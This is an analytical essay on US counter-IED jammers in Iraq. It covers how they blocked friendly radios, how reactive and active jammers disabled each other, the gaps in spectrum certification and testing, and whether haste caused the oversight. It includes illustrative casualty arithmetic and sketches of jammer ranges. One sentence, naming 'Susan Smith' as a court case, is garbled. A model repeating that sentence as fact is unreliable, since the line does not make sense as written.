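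General William Wallace, head of the Army's Training and Doctrine Command, said in March 2007 that soldiers in Iraq had until recently been turning off their jammers to communicate, according to Route Fifty's *Army can now jam IEDs without disrupting communications* (2007). Wallace believed Navy specialists had solved the problem for the time being, partly because he had heard no complaints on a recent trip to the region. That is weak evidence only two months after NAVSEA's request.

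Some soldiers left the jammers in their shipping containers, and interference was only one of their reasons. The jammers also arrived without a system for training people to use them. A former Marine commander recalled that the regiment knew only that a box would appear and make the vehicles hotter. Crews were unsure how to check that a jammer was working, or which vehicles in a convoy should carry one when there were too few for all of them. Tactics were based largely on rumour, a Navy captain told Atkinson, and one rumour was that jammers set off bombs.

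Even a well-informed crew might sometimes have chosen the radio over the jammer. The jammer protected against one kind of attack, while the radio helped in a firefight, after a road accident, or when the crew had to warn another patrol. In early 2006, radio-controlled bombs were common enough in some areas to make the jammer very valuable, but a crew elsewhere might have faced few of them and still needed its radio every day.

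### The choice in numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how much the decision to use the jammer depends on trust in it. Suppose a patrol has a 1 percent chance of meeting a radio-controlled bomb, which kills one person unless the jammer stops it. The patrol also has a 5 percent chance of urgently needing its radio, and if it cannot call then, there is a 10 percent chance that someone dies as a result. When the jammer is on, it blocks the radio for the whole patrol.

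With the jammer off, bombs kill 10 people per 1,000 patrols. With the jammer on, the loss of the radio costs 5 percent of 10 percent, which is 0.5 percent, or 5 deaths per 1,000 patrols. The bombs that the jammer misses add to this. If *s* is the share of bombs it stops, then:

deaths per 1,000 patrols with the jammer on = 10 × (1 − *s*) + 5

This is lower than 10 only if *s* is more than one half, so the jammer has to stop more than half of the bombs to save lives overall.

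| Share of bombs stopped | Deaths per 1,000 patrols, jammer on | Deaths per 1,000 patrols, jammer off |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 | 10 |
| 40% | 11 | 10 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 80% | 7 | 10 |
| 100% | 5 | 10 |

The top row describes a jammer that still blocks the radio but no longer protects anyone, which leaves the patrol worse off than if it had no jammer. Government Executive similarly reported that the rushed technology of those years sometimes left troops worse off than before.

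Suppose the jammer stops 80 percent of bombs, but the crew believes it stops only 40 percent. The crew estimates 11 deaths per 1,000 patrols with the jammer on and 10 with it off, so it switches the jammer off. The true figures are 7 with it on and 10 with it off. The crew has reasoned correctly from what it believes, but its distrust of the jammer leads to three more deaths per 1,000 patrols.

The crew would be slow to correct the mistake from experience. Over 100 patrols with the jammer on, it would expect to meet about one radio-controlled bomb and have about five urgent calls fail. It would notice every failed call, but probably nobody would notice if the jammer stopped the bomb. A crew that judged the jammer by what it had seen would therefore tend to rate it too low.

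The threshold of one half depends heavily on the numbers chosen. If only half of the bombs that got through killed someone, even a perfect jammer would only break even. If instead the jammer blocked the radio in only one emergency out of four, it would be worth running if it stopped more than an eighth of the bombs. Reducing interference therefore saves lives both because more calls get through and because crews have less reason to switch off a jammer that works.

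The example also leaves out that real crews briefly turned the jammer off to make a call, then turned it on again. If four out of five blocked urgent calls got through this way, the jammer would be worth running once it stopped more than a tenth of the bombs, ignoring the short time without protection. This is much better than leaving the jammer off for the whole patrol, but it doesn't help with incoming messages, because a crew whose radio is blocked does not know that anyone is trying to reach it.

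### Evidence on casualties

The most serious claim in the record comes from an unnamed senior officer in Baghdad who, according to Atkinson, said that investigations of some fatal attacks had found a trigger that "could have been stopped by proper jamming".

The statement gives no reason for the missing or inadequate jamming. A crew might have switched its jammer off to use the radio, or a radio might have made the jammer ineffective. The vehicle might equally have had no jammer, a broken one, or one with out-of-date settings. Macy said that some troops turned their jammers on and wrongly believed they were protected, because they did not know how to use them. Only some of these deaths, and perhaps few, would be attributable to electronic fratricide.

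Government Executive states outright that the interference caused casualties, both from bombs and in other ways, but it describes no incident.

A British inquest gives a much more detailed account of two deaths, though from a different cause. Privates Ben Ford, 18, and Damian Wright, 23, died in September 2007 when a radio-controlled bomb hit their patrol north of Lashkar Gah, in Helmand province, Afghanistan. An interpreter later died too. The Independent's *Coroner criticises Army over lack of bomb-jamming kits*, written during the inquest, reports that the British convoy did not have enough jammers for all its vehicles, so some relied on driving close to Danish vehicles that had them. The Danish jammer on the vehicle ahead had failed midway through the patrol. The platoon commander, Lieutenant Jack Bellfield, told the coroner that nobody had informed the British troops until afterwards.

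The reported evidence was about a failed jammer, not interference. Named witnesses described how soldiers could lose their protection without knowing it. The evidence also shows the danger of having no working jammer, which a crew accepted when it turned one off to talk by radio.

Susan Smith, a British court case over deaths and injuries from IEDs in Iraq, also concerned missing equipment. According to the later judgment in *The Queen on the application of Long v Secretary of State for Defence* (2015), the claimants argued that the soldiers should have had better armoured vehicles with electronic countermeasures, and a majority of the Supreme Court allowed the claims to go to trial. As that judgment summarises them, the claims did not concern jammers blocking radios.

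Much of the detail about what American crews did comes from people Atkinson does not name, including the contractor who spoke of "jam or talk" and the senior officer in Baghdad. Anonymity is unsurprising in a secret programme. According to the first part of Atkinson's series, ten serving or retired senior officers reviewed the findings for accuracy and security, which makes serious factual errors less likely. But all ten had worked on the campaign against IEDs, so the review was not independent, and they may have asked for details to be removed on security grounds.

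Named officials support the central claims. Macy and Timerman confirmed that jammers disrupted friendly equipment, Wallace confirmed that soldiers turned jammers off to communicate, and Paige Atkins confirmed that commanders had to choose between systems. The press reports from early 2007 add less support than independent reports would. Vanden Brook and Route Fifty seem to have worked from the same Navy notice, and Route Fifty and Government Executive both quote Grimes, apparently from the same conference.

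None of these accounts gives a number of deaths from interference, and a reliable number would be hard to produce even with full access to military records. An investigator would need to know whether the jammer was on, why it was off if it wasn't, and whether it would have stopped the bomb. Deaths from blocked calls would be even harder to find. If a wounded soldier died because a request for evacuation did not get through, the record would presumably list the wound as the cause of death and might not mention a jammer.

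## When jammers disabled one another

Jammers could also stop other jammers from working. According to Government Executive, the military called this "CREW fratricide," and it left troops unprotected. The Wilson Quarterly also mentions the problem and attributes it to the number of devices in the field. Neither explains the mechanism. The effect is puzzling at first because two jammers should produce more jamming than one.

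One jammer more likely disabled another by diverting it to the wrong target than by cancelling its signal, which is how Government Executive describes the problem. Literal cancellation is unlikely because two radio waves cancel only if they have the same frequency and strength and are exactly out of step, and two jammers running independently would not stay that way for more than an instant. On average their powers add, so two equally strong jammers in one channel deliver 3 dB more power than one.

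### The deadly embrace

In a deadly embrace, two jammers react to each other's signals so that neither protects anyone. A one-sided version needs only one reactive jammer, which listens before it transmits, and one active jammer, which does not. Warlock Green, which was reactive, and Warlock Red, which was active, were such a pair. The failure went like this:

1. Red transmits continuously on the frequencies of the triggers it is meant to block.
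2. Green's receiver, on the same vehicle or one nearby, picks up Red's signal.
3. The signal is strong and lies where a trigger might be, so Green classifies it as a trigger.
4. Green transmits against it.
5. Someone presses the button on a real trigger of the kind that only Green can block. Green is occupied with Red, and the command reaches the bomb.

Red would presumably have kept blocking the simpler triggers it was designed for. But the crew lost the protection Green was meant to add, and could not easily notice, because both jammers were on and transmitting. There is no public count of how often this happened in Iraq, or of any resulting deaths.

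A convoy could set off the problem in another convoy that it never saw. Over flat ground, with both antennas 2 metres up, the hypothetical 10-watt, 400 MHz jammer from the earlier example could set off a reactive jammer up to about 1.5 km away. This assumes that the reactive jammer responds to anything above −75 dBm, the threshold in the civilian vehicle-network study. Sorting signals by type would reduce the problem, but sorting is harder because a jamming signal has to occupy the same frequencies as a trigger signal.

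Some reactive jammers might be able to transmit against several signals at once. This avoids a complete failure, but the jammer has to divide its power among the signals. If it spreads 10 watts evenly over nine false signals and one real trigger, it uses only 1 watt against the trigger. In free space, it can then block the trigger at about a third of the distance it could with all 10 watts.

Two reactive jammers can keep triggering each other. The first transmits against a stray signal, the second detects that transmission and responds, and the first then detects the response. The exchange will continue even if the original signal disappears, because each jammer stops only when the other does. Software agents that react to one another can get into similar loops.

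### Buchanan's account

Lieutenant General Walter Buchanan, who commanded US air forces in the region, said that a "smart system" for jamming IEDs in Iraq had "found itself fighting with another smart electronic system", and that the two had locked on to each other. He blamed a lack of coordination.

Wave Farm's *U.S. frequency jamming in Iraq* (2007) has the fullest version of these remarks, reproduced from a post on the blog Defense Tech. The post quotes Aviation Week's *Iraq's Electromagnetic Environment Is Polluted*. That article's opening matches the quoted passage about Central Command almost word for word, so the blog probably copied the rest accurately too. A companion Aviation Week item, *Electronic warfare systems need more coordination, general says*, reports Buchanan's warning that the risk of electronic fratricide rises as systems become more numerous and sophisticated.

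Buchanan is a named commander with no obvious reason to invent the lock-on, so the quotation is good evidence that one happened. But it does not name either system, and the second system may not have been a jammer on a vehicle, so the quotation cannot count as a second report of the Green and Red case.

Jamming aircraft could also disrupt the jammers that bomb squads relied on. The Air Force's Compass Call, a modified C-130 transport, and the Navy's EA-6B Prowler could jam radio and mobile-phone traffic for miles around. According to Wave Farm, bomb squads around Baghdad sometimes stopped work and went back to their bunks because of the interference.

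Because of its height, an aircraft has a clear path to the ground, so its signal weakens roughly as it would in free space, without the extra loss that signals from ground vehicles suffer. If an aircraft transmits 1,000 watts at 400 MHz from 10 km away, the signal reaches the ground at about −44.5 dBm, still 30 dB above the threshold used earlier. A reactive jammer there might respond to the aircraft's signal or fail to detect a weak trigger signal beneath it. Moving the bomb squad a few hundred metres would barely change the strength of the aircraft's signal.

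Buchanan also said that the air force planned its jamming around people working near IEDs "so that we don't unintentionally set them off". The rumour among troops that jammers detonated bombs therefore had some basis, at least for jamming from the air, though Buchanan did not say that jamming had ever set one off.

According to Buchanan, the spectrum in Iraq was so crowded that a Predator drone flying from Balad, the main US air base there, risked losing its control link 35 miles out, compared with 120 miles in Afghanistan. If the equipment was the same and signals spread as in free space, the background interference in Iraq was about twelve times as strong. Buchanan attributed the shorter range to communication systems sharing similar bands, so jammers may account for only part of it.

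### Why testing one jammer could not reveal the fault

On a test range with no other jammers, Green detects a trigger, transmits against it, and blocks the command. Red also passes its own test. Both devices meet their specifications, and neither has a broken part. The fault comes from the combination of Red's transmissions and Green's rule for choosing what to block, so it occurs only when the two are within range of each other.

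A tester could reproduce the problem with Green alone by playing it a recording of Red's signal. But the tester would first have to consider that Green might encounter Red, and would then effectively be testing the two together.

Other military equipment fails in the same way. *Electronic Protective Measures* (Smith and Tourangeau, 2021) describes new radar antennas on American aircraft that work well but disrupt nearby radar warning receivers, which alert a crew that an enemy radar is watching. The older antennas used specific frequencies, which the receivers could ignore. The new ones use such a wide range of frequencies that a receiver set to ignore them all would be almost useless. The paper also cites convoys whose jammers were "jamming as designed" while their radios failed, and says that soldiers died after convoys switched the jammers off to call for help.

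The radar example also shows why setting Green to ignore Red's frequencies would not have been a good solution. Green would then have missed any real trigger on those frequencies that Red failed to block. Engineers would also have needed a similar exception for every other jammer in the country, and each exception would have made Green less useful.

### Counting the combinations

A set of *n* jammer types contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 different pairs, because each type can be paired with *n* − 1 others and multiplying *n* by *n* − 1 counts every pair twice. The 14 types in use in early 2006 therefore formed 91 pairs. They also formed 364 triples, from the formula *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6.

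Jammers also have settings that determine which signals they block and how. If each type has five possible settings, a pair of types has 25 combinations and a triple has 125.

| Tested together | Combinations of types | Tests with five settings each |
|---|---|---|
| One jammer | 14 | 70 |
| Two different types | 91 | 2,275 |
| Three different types | 364 | 45,500 |

At ten tests a day, testing the jammers singly would take a week. Testing the pairs would take more than seven months without a day off, and testing the triples would take about twelve and a half years. None of these tests includes a radio. Repeating the pair tests with ten kinds of friendly radio, one at a time, would increase the number of tests from 2,275 to 22,750.

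The table also leaves out the 210 tests needed for pairs of the same type, although two Greens in one convoy may react to each other just as Green reacts to Red. The Iraqi army had its own jammers too, according to Government Executive, and each additional type would have to be tested against all the existing ones. A fifteenth type would add 350 tests with other types, compared with only 25 for the second type fielded. Adding one setting to one jammer requires 65 tests against the other 13 types, and the military had to change settings whenever bomb makers changed triggers.

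### What an engineer can leave out

Nobody would run all of these tests, and some can safely be skipped because the fault is physically impossible. Two active jammers cannot get into a deadly embrace, since neither monitors for signals. If eight of the 14 types were active, 28 of the 91 pairs could be skipped, reducing the 2,275 tests to 1,575. This holds only for pairs, because signals from two active jammers can mix and produce a new frequency, which may trigger a reactive jammer nearby.

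Testers can also skip a test when two jammers are so far apart that one's signal is too weak to register at the other, because the pair is safe at that distance. A computer can check this much faster than a field team. *CREW Modeling of Effectiveness and Compatibility for Operational Test and Evaluation* (Sjoberg, Szymanski and colleagues, 2008) describes a Naval Research Laboratory program that calculated signal strengths along a convoy's route, allowing for terrain, buildings and the metal body of the vehicle. For a reactive jammer, it also included the path from the trigger to the jammer's receiver. The program could run many combinations of settings under identical conditions, and its results agreed well with measurements on a test range.

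The program was less suited to finding a deadly embrace. It could calculate whether Red's signal was strong enough for Green to detect, but whether Green then classified that signal as a trigger depended on the signal's detailed shape and on Green's software. In 2008 Sjoberg and colleagues were still adding the ability to model actual waveforms. The program could rule out pairs of jammers that were too far apart to affect each other, but the remaining pairs still had to be tested with the real devices.

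Leaving a pair of jammers untested because they are supposed to be in different places is riskier. Units move, and convoys from different countries share roads, as the British and Danish vehicles did in Helmand. Testing Acorn with Green might have looked pointless because Acorn went to Afghanistan and Green to Iraq, but an engineer can rely on separation only if someone enforces it.

Testing only the extreme settings is enough for power, because a jammer that doesn't disturb its neighbour at full power should not do so at half power. With the type of signal, this approach can miss a problem, because a setting in the middle of the list may most resemble a trigger.

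An engineer could instead run all 14 types at once, which would test 91 pairs together. Covering every pair of settings would take more than 25 such tests. If a test failed, the engineer would have to find out which jammers caused it. A pass wouldn't prove that every pair works, because a third jammer may block the trigger that a faulty pair lets through. The Navy later tested jammers in pairs to check whether two types running together could still stop a bomb.

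### Taking turns

Engineers solved the problem by making Green and Red take turns transmitting, for a few milliseconds at a time. Green ignores its receiver while Red transmits. When Red stops, Green can listen for trigger signals and jam them without detecting Red. This allowed engineers to combine the two in one unit, where the antennas are too close together for distance to prevent interference.

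A single unit also makes timing easier, because one clock can control both jammers. Jammers on separate vehicles need synchronized clocks. Two ordinary clocks, each wrong by one part in a million, can drift apart by two microseconds every second, or 0.2 milliseconds in 100 seconds. The clocks therefore need regular correction, ideally by a signal that the jammers don't block.

When jammers take turns, however, each protects the crew only part of the time. With two jammers, each gets slightly less than half the time, because a short pause is needed at each changeover. The figures below are invented and use a pause of 0.2 milliseconds.

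| Length of each turn | Share of time each jammer can transmit | Each silence lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 48% | 5.4 ms |
| 1 ms | 42% | 1.4 ms |
| 0.2 ms | 25% | 0.6 ms |

A jammer that loses half its transmission time may still let through fewer than half of the bombs, because a trigger's message takes time to send, and if each silence is short compared with the message, some of the jamming still falls on it. That favours short turns, but as turns get shorter, the pauses take up more of the time. Green also has to spend part of its turn listening. Even so, Green is much more useful with a quarter of the time than when it is occupied with Red all the time.

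Turn-taking is difficult with many jammers. If 14 devices each had a separate turn, none could transmit more than about 7 percent of the time. A better scheme gives each turn to a type. Every Red in the convoy transmits at once, then every Green listens for a short period and transmits for another. The number of turns then depends on the number of types and does not grow as vehicles are added.

The technique has remained useful. Northrop Grumman (2024) advertises a "flexible timing protocol" in a later jammer, though its stated purpose is to avoid interrupting friendly communications. Timing protects only devices that follow the same schedule, so a Green and a Red that shared a clock could still react to signals from an Iraqi army jammer, a coalition convoy or an aircraft overhead.

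## Whether the interference was examined before fielding

To say that nobody examined the interference before the jammers went to war could mean any of four things:

1. Nobody could have foreseen it.
2. Engineers expected jammers in general to disturb radios, but nobody measured what these jammers did to these radios.
3. Someone measured it, but only after troops had the jammers.
4. The people who sent the jammers knew about the interference and accepted it.

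The Army was simply unlucky under the first meaning, but it may have made no mistake under the fourth, because a jammer that blocks a radio can still save more lives than are lost because of the interference. Which meaning fits depends on the date and the jammer, since Warlock Green reached Iraq in March 2003 and Warlock Red more than a year later.

### What the Army could have foreseen

The first meaning is easy to reject, at least for radios. In May 2001 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Defense Spectrum Management* that interference between electronic systems had already limited military missions many times. In one incident, during operations in the Balkans, an engine on a jamming aircraft shut down when the aircraft began to transmit.

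The U.S. Army regulation *Army Management of the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (1997) also has a chapter on programmes for compatibility and interference and another on obtaining frequencies for new equipment. Mattis testified that troops at first kept jammer power low enough for their radios to work, which suggests that somebody expected the interference or discovered it very quickly.

Other parts of the problem were harder to foresee. The engineers who built Green for the invasion could not have tested it beside a Red, and nobody knew in early 2003 how powerful later jammers would have to be. The number of jammers may also have been a surprise at first, but by August 2003 Colonel Jette expected every vehicle to need one. Anyone who agreed with him had good reason to ask how the jammers would affect the vehicles' radios.

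### The ordinary safeguards

Spectrum certification is the official review of whether a new transmitter or receiver can operate among existing users of the radio spectrum. Under GAO's 2001 definition, reviewers check that the equipment complies with the rules for its band and that frequencies will be available. They also predict how compatible it will be with other radio equipment and consider whether a prototype needs compatibility tests.

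GAO's *Spectrum Management in Defense Acquisitions* (2003) describes how the review worked when the military fielded the first Warlocks. The manufacturer supplied technical details, and the programme office submitted them on a standard form. The service's frequency office checked the form and sent it to a joint military board, which collected comments from the other services, the regional commands, civilian spectrum managers and the countries where troops would use the equipment. A developer could apply at four stages, from first concept to operation, and needed the board's guidance before signing a contract for full-scale development.

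A jammer fits this process badly in one respect, because it has to transmit in other users' bands. But predicting compatibility is more relevant to a jammer than to almost any other device. A reviewer with Green's technical details and a list of Army radios would have had obvious grounds to ask for a test.

From October 2000, the Pentagon's separate acquisition rules also required the managers of all its programmes to design equipment to be compatible with other electronics and with its surroundings, and to obtain certification. The previous version had not mentioned electromagnetic effects. GAO thought the new procedures reasonable, but they were less than six months old when it reviewed them and no weapon system had gone through the whole process. A later revision kept the requirements but, as GAO noted in 2003, removed much of the wording about spectrum.

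Urgent fielding left little time to examine interference. The Navy got the first Acorns to Afghanistan 45 days after the request, while certification required comments from several organisations and sometimes from foreign governments. GAO found that the certification process was lengthy and that officials doubted it could keep up with programmes that field new versions of equipment in quick succession. Iraq also had no regulator to consult after the invasion.

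Neither GAO nor Atkinson mentions a certification request for the Warlocks. The Army may have skipped the review, obtained a waiver, or filed the form and shipped the jammers before the comments came back. GAO did its research between April 2002 and March 2003, the month the first five Warlocks went into Iraq, so it finished too early to examine how the Army had handled them. The earliest compatibility tests on the public record date from a year later. There may have been an earlier classified test, but if so, it led to no known warning to crews.

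### How often ordinary programmes skipped the checks

Many programmes did not follow the rules even in peacetime. In October 1998 the Pentagon's Inspector General, its internal auditor, identified 89 systems that US forces had deployed in Europe, the Pacific and Asia without approval for their frequencies, according to RCR Wireless' *Pentagon Slams Auction Policy*. Route Fifty's *IG tells Navy to conform with frequency regs* (1998) reports 50 uncertified systems in Korea and 28 in Japan. The uncertified systems included the Patriot air-defence missile, a project that was neither rushed nor obscure.

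Brigadier General James Bryan, who was responsible for communications at Pacific Command, told Route Fifty there was "no denying" that some equipment lacked clearance. As a result, South Korea granted the Patriot frequencies for only 90 days at a time, and even those interfered with civilian mobile phones. The Inspector General warned that if South Korea refused to renew them, the missile battalion could not do its job.

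The staff of the Joint Chiefs generally agreed with the findings but disputed the emphasis. They argued that governments were selling too much spectrum to commercial users, and that the procedural failures were minor by comparison. That may have been true of frequencies in Korea, but it would not excuse failing to check a new jammer against the Army's own radios, since that check needed no foreign government's permission.

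Two years later, the Defense Science Board's *DoD Frequency Spectrum Issues* (2000), by a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, concluded that developers often skipped spectrum coordination and that enforcement was "nonexistent". As a result, the military could not use some of its new systems in the 1999 Kosovo campaign. The panel counted only about 150 government and military spectrum managers worldwide, assisted by a larger number of contractors.

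GAO found similar problems in 2003. Most programmes applied for certification late, often after they had made the main design decisions. The Air Force had to redesign the B-2 bomber's radar because it was likely to interfere with the main users of its frequency band. The Remote Ordnance Neutralization System, a bomb-disposal robot, had a purpose close to that of the jammers. The military bought it without operational certification, and the robots went into the field with significant limitations until engineers reconfigured them.

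Some programme managers didn't know about the requirement, and others found the guidance unclear. Managers also had to pass each development milestone to get the next round of money, and nobody effectively enforced certification. A few obtained advice and ignored it. GAO attributes this partly to misplaced confidence in past experience, citing a drone for protecting troops as one example. The Pentagon agreed with the findings, but said a missing certificate alone should not stop a programme from passing a milestone.

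These reports show that the checks often failed even without the pressure of war, but they don't establish the failure rate, because the auditors picked examples and the Pentagon kept no figures on how many programmes obtained certification on time. GAO also described more late applications than outright omissions, and a late review can still prompt a fix before many units reach the field.

### The tests of spring 2004

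In spring 2004 the Army Electronic Proving Ground, a test centre in Arizona, examined how Warlocks affected military communications. According to press accounts of its leaked report, Warlock Red blocked three common types of radio.

The Warlock Green tests measured interference after fielding, which is the third of the four meanings. By then, the first Greens had been in Iraq for a year, and almost 100 Warlocks had been there since the previous summer. The second meaning best fits the months before the tests, because the Army had every reason to expect interference but there is no public evidence that it had measured any.

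The dates differ for Red, which Atkinson (2007) reports began arriving in Iraq in the summer of 2004. If that is right, the Army learned that Red blocked common radios a few months before sending it to Iraq in quantity. Some jammers may have gone earlier for trials, but the Army had measured Red's main side effect before most crews received one.

A test can show that a jammer can block a radio, but not how often it would do so on patrol. That depends on which radios a vehicle carries and how far away the other end of the link is. But Red and the radios were American equipment, and the conflict appeared on an American range, so the proving ground's result did not depend on anything specific to Baghdad.

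The Pentagon tightened its general policy at almost the same time. According to GAO, it reissued its spectrum directive in June 2004 in response to the 2003 review and to instructions from Congress. Anyone developing or acquiring radio equipment now had to determine in writing, as early as possible in development, that there was reasonable assurance the equipment could operate in the available spectrum. The directive was aimed at new projects, and it is unclear whether it also covered repeat orders of a jammer already in use.

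### The order of January 2005

On 13 January 2005, well over six months after the tests, the Army ordered 1,440 more Warlocks, half of them Reds, for $56 million. The Army had wanted a different jammer. Brigadier General Joseph Votel, who led the Pentagon's task force on IEDs, was counting on Duke, and on 1 December 2004 the Army had told manufacturers that it intended to phase out the Warlocks.

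EDO, which made the Warlocks, responded within days that it would start laying off workers. That alarmed Representative Duncan Hunter, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, who blocked an Army request to move $2 billion between accounts. Votel argued with Robert Simmons, the committee's staff director, in a meeting that two participants described to Atkinson as stormy. Simmons objected that Duke was unproven and already had testing problems, while the Warlocks worked "within a limited spectrum". Votel took the matter to General Cody, who took it to Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary. Wolfowitz agreed to keep the Warlock line open, and Hunter then released the money.

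Whether the interference was "known and accepted" depends on whose knowledge counts. One of the Army's test centres had measured the problem, so in that sense the Army knew. Atkinson's account of the dispute covers whether Duke was ready and whether the factory would stay open, but does not mention interference with radios. Cody, Wolfowitz and Hunter may never have heard of the test result, or they may have known it and thought the answer too obvious to discuss.

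A fully informed buyer could reasonably have placed the same order. The low-power triggers that Red was meant to block became rare over the year to mid-2005, and Reds probably contributed to the decline. Timerman later defended the rush to field jammers, and his argument also supports accepting the interference.

If the Army had knowingly accepted the interference, though, it would probably have taken the easy step of warning the crews and giving them a procedure for talking. Instead, crews in the winter of 2004–05 were learning about it from rumour and failed calls. Most likely, the knowledge stayed in one part of the Army while another part made the decision. If so, none of the four meanings quite fits the January order, because the people who accepted the interference were not those who had measured it.

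### Why nobody dealt with it sooner

The accounts suggest six causes, but they did not all apply at the same time. A cause that began in 2004, for example, cannot explain why nobody ran a test in 2003.

| Suggested cause | At work by March 2003? | At work by January 2005? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost expertise in electronic warfare | Yes | Yes |
| The "51 percent solution" | No, it dates from August 2004 | Yes |
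| Pressure from Congress | No clear evidence | Yes, on the order itself |
| Secrecy | Yes | Yes |
| No survey of Baghdad's airwaves | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody responsible for the combination | Yes | Yes |

The Army had largely given up electronic warfare, the use of radio energy to attack or protect, after the Cold War. King (2019), in *Electronic Warfare and Organizational Encopresis*, traces the decline. In 1988 the Army fielded Trafficjam, a jammer that weighed more than 10,000 pounds. It also had whole battalions for electronic warfare and intelligence, but budget and troop cuts in the 1990s weakened them, and the Army came to rely on aircraft from the other services. King, an Army intelligence officer writing as a staff-college student, puts much of the blame on the Army's Intelligence Branch, which was responsible for electronic warfare until 2005. That judgement is open to doubt, but the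 chronology matches what officers told Atkinson. An Army scientist said that by early 2005 the Army "didn't have the competency" to deal with the spectrum.

Some expertise remained. Army engineers in New Jersey had built Warlock Green, and the proving ground was able to measure what Warlock Red did to radios. Expertise was scarce in the offices and units that chose and used the jammers. Votel, who joked that he was "a C student" in the subject, had a staff made up largely of contractors and of officers on loan for a few months. The loss of expertise therefore explains very well why crews and commanders misunderstood the jammers, but less well why the laboratories took a year to test them with radios.

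The "51 percent solution" was a rule of thumb that General John Abizaid, who commanded US forces in the Middle East, gave his staff in August 2004. He would accept any device or technique against IEDs with a better than even chance of success. He told Votel that Iraq was "the greatest testing ground in the world". The rule came after the spring tests, so it cannot have delayed them, but it may have made sending more jammers easier without resolving the interference. General Vines's "30 percent solution" of 2002 reflected a similar attitude.

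Accepting a device with a 51 percent chance of success is sensible if the worst outcome is that it doesn't work. It is less sensible if the device can also harm the equipment around it. Suppose two jammers each have a 51 percent chance of working, independently of each other. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.49², or 76 percent, so sending both looks clearly better than sending one. Now suppose there is a probability *q* that the two disable each other when they are used together:

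chance that a crew with both jammers has a working one = 0.76 × (1 − *q*)

If *q* is more than about one third, this falls below 51 percent, and the crew would have been better off with one jammer. A commander who asked only whether each device would probably work would still send both.

Members of Congress and their staff also encouraged Votel's task force to take risks, expect many failures, and pay for several competing jammers at once. Funding several designs was a reasonable hedge against one failing, but every new type added pairs that nobody had tested. Press coverage added to the pressure. According to *Army Snaps Up Jammers*, the New York Times had drawn attention to how few troops had jammers, and the Army added $42 million to a Warlock budget of $4.7 million in December 2004.

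GAO addressed both its 2001 and 2003 reports on spectrum problems to Hunter, among others, which makes his part slightly awkward. But he may not have read them closely or connected a review of radars and missiles with a roadside-bomb jammer. There is also no good evidence that Congress was pressing for jammers in early 2003, so it is unlikely to be responsible for the lack of a test at the start.

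Secrecy plausibly contributed, but nobody has documented a test that it prevented. Shachtman writes that soldiers would not acknowledge that the jammers existed and that the military sent reporters out of the country for mentioning them. Atkinson reports that classification rules barred sharing secret information even with close allies, which made it hard to draw on what the British had learned in Northern Ireland. British engineers with decades of practice might have pointed out the conflict with radios. Secrecy may also explain why the 2004 result spread so poorly within the Army, but this is a guess.

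The Army did not need to know anything about Baghdad to find out whether Red blocked an American radio on the same vehicle. The failure to survey the city's airwaves mainly affected whether a jammer could pick out a trigger among doorbells and taxi radios. The Pentagon later spent millions of dollars trying to repair that failure by imitating Baghdad's signals in laboratories and on a range in Arizona.

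The best-supported cause is that nobody was responsible for how the jammers and radios worked together. The Army bought Greens and Reds, the Marines favoured a jammer called ICE, Special Forces had another, and the Rapid Equipping Force ordered its own prototypes. The radios belonged to other programmes. Admiral Macy, whose organisation had to deal with the results, said, "There was no coordination." GAO had found in 2003 that no Pentagon official was clearly in charge of spectrum questions in weapons buying, and that other officials regarded them as a matter for the communications staff. This lack of responsibility was present throughout and explains why jammers interfered with both radios and each other. It ended, at least on paper, when the Pentagon put the Navy in charge of coordinating all the jammers, shortly before February 2006.

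The task force made the same kind of mistake with equipment unrelated to radio. It spent $9.4 million on 728 armoured suits for the gunners in Humvee turrets. The suits were unbearably hot, so engineers added cooling units from helicopters and plugged them into the Humvees, where they burned out the alternators. "We hadn't thought this through," an Army colonel told Atkinson. The suits, cooling units and Humvees each worked on their own, and the task force discovered the problem only by connecting them.

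### Did haste cause the oversight?

Haste is the obvious explanation, and most of the causes above are connected with it. Written out, the argument is:

1. The military sent the jammers in a great hurry.
2. Without the hurry, someone would have tested them with friendly radios first.
3. That test would have revealed the interference.
4. The military would have acted on the result.
5. Therefore haste caused the interference that troops suffered.

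Nobody seriously disputes the first premise. The second is doubtful because so many unhurried programmes skipped their checks too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 percent of ordinary programmes and 95 percent of urgent ones skip a compatibility check. Of every 95 urgent programmes that skip it, 60 would have skipped it anyway, assuming that urgency never makes anyone more careful. Haste accounts for the other 35, or 37 percent of the skipped checks. With these figures, the Warlocks would more likely than not have gone untested even in peacetime. If only 20 percent of ordinary programmes skipped the check, haste would account for 79 percent. No one has the real figures, so the second premise could be true, but it needs more support than the fact that people were in a hurry.

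Haste can also explain, at most, why the Army didn't run a test before the first shipment. The Army could have sent every Warlock it had to Iraq and tested one from the next batch at home the same month. It had almost 300 of the Shortstop systems that engineers turned into Greens. Since the test didn't have to delay any shipments, it seems more likely that it took a year because nobody was responsible for it.

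The third premise holds for Red and common radios, because the spring 2004 tests revealed the interference. Duke is a strong counterexample for the wider problem, because the Army held it back for extra tests and adjustments and it still performed badly when it reached Iraq in February 2006. *If you don't go after the network, you're never going to stop* (Atkinson, 2007) quotes a senior Pentagon official as saying "it was looking like a turkey".

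Duke's early failure supports only limited conclusions. Duke went from contract to combat in eight months, which is very fast for a complicated military system, so its history does not show how a slower programme would have turned out. Its reported trouble was with the electromagnetic environment as a whole, which is a different problem from blocking the radio on the same vehicle. A jammer can pass every test against American radios and still lose track of triggers in Baghdad. Duke also recovered, becoming a valued jammer in Iraq and later replacing Acorns in Afghanistan. Its early failure is good evidence that testing at home was not sufficient, but it does not show that testing was useless.

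Premise four is the weakest. By January 2005 the Army had the result for Red, and it still ordered 720 more. Congressional pressure and the lack of a ready alternative influenced that order more than a shortage of time for testing did. Better information in 2003 would have helped only if it had reached someone with the authority and willingness to use it.

A more defensible argument is that haste probably delayed the measurement and certainly made the result harder to act on. By the time the proving ground had the result, insurgents were planting bombs every day, crews were asking for jammers, and the only jammers ready to ship were the ones that blocked radios.

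### The cost of waiting

Defenders of the rush can reply that soldiers were dying while tests ran, which is a serious objection to any test that delays delivery. In the first half of 2004, bombs killed more than 100 American soldiers in Iraq, or about eight every two weeks.

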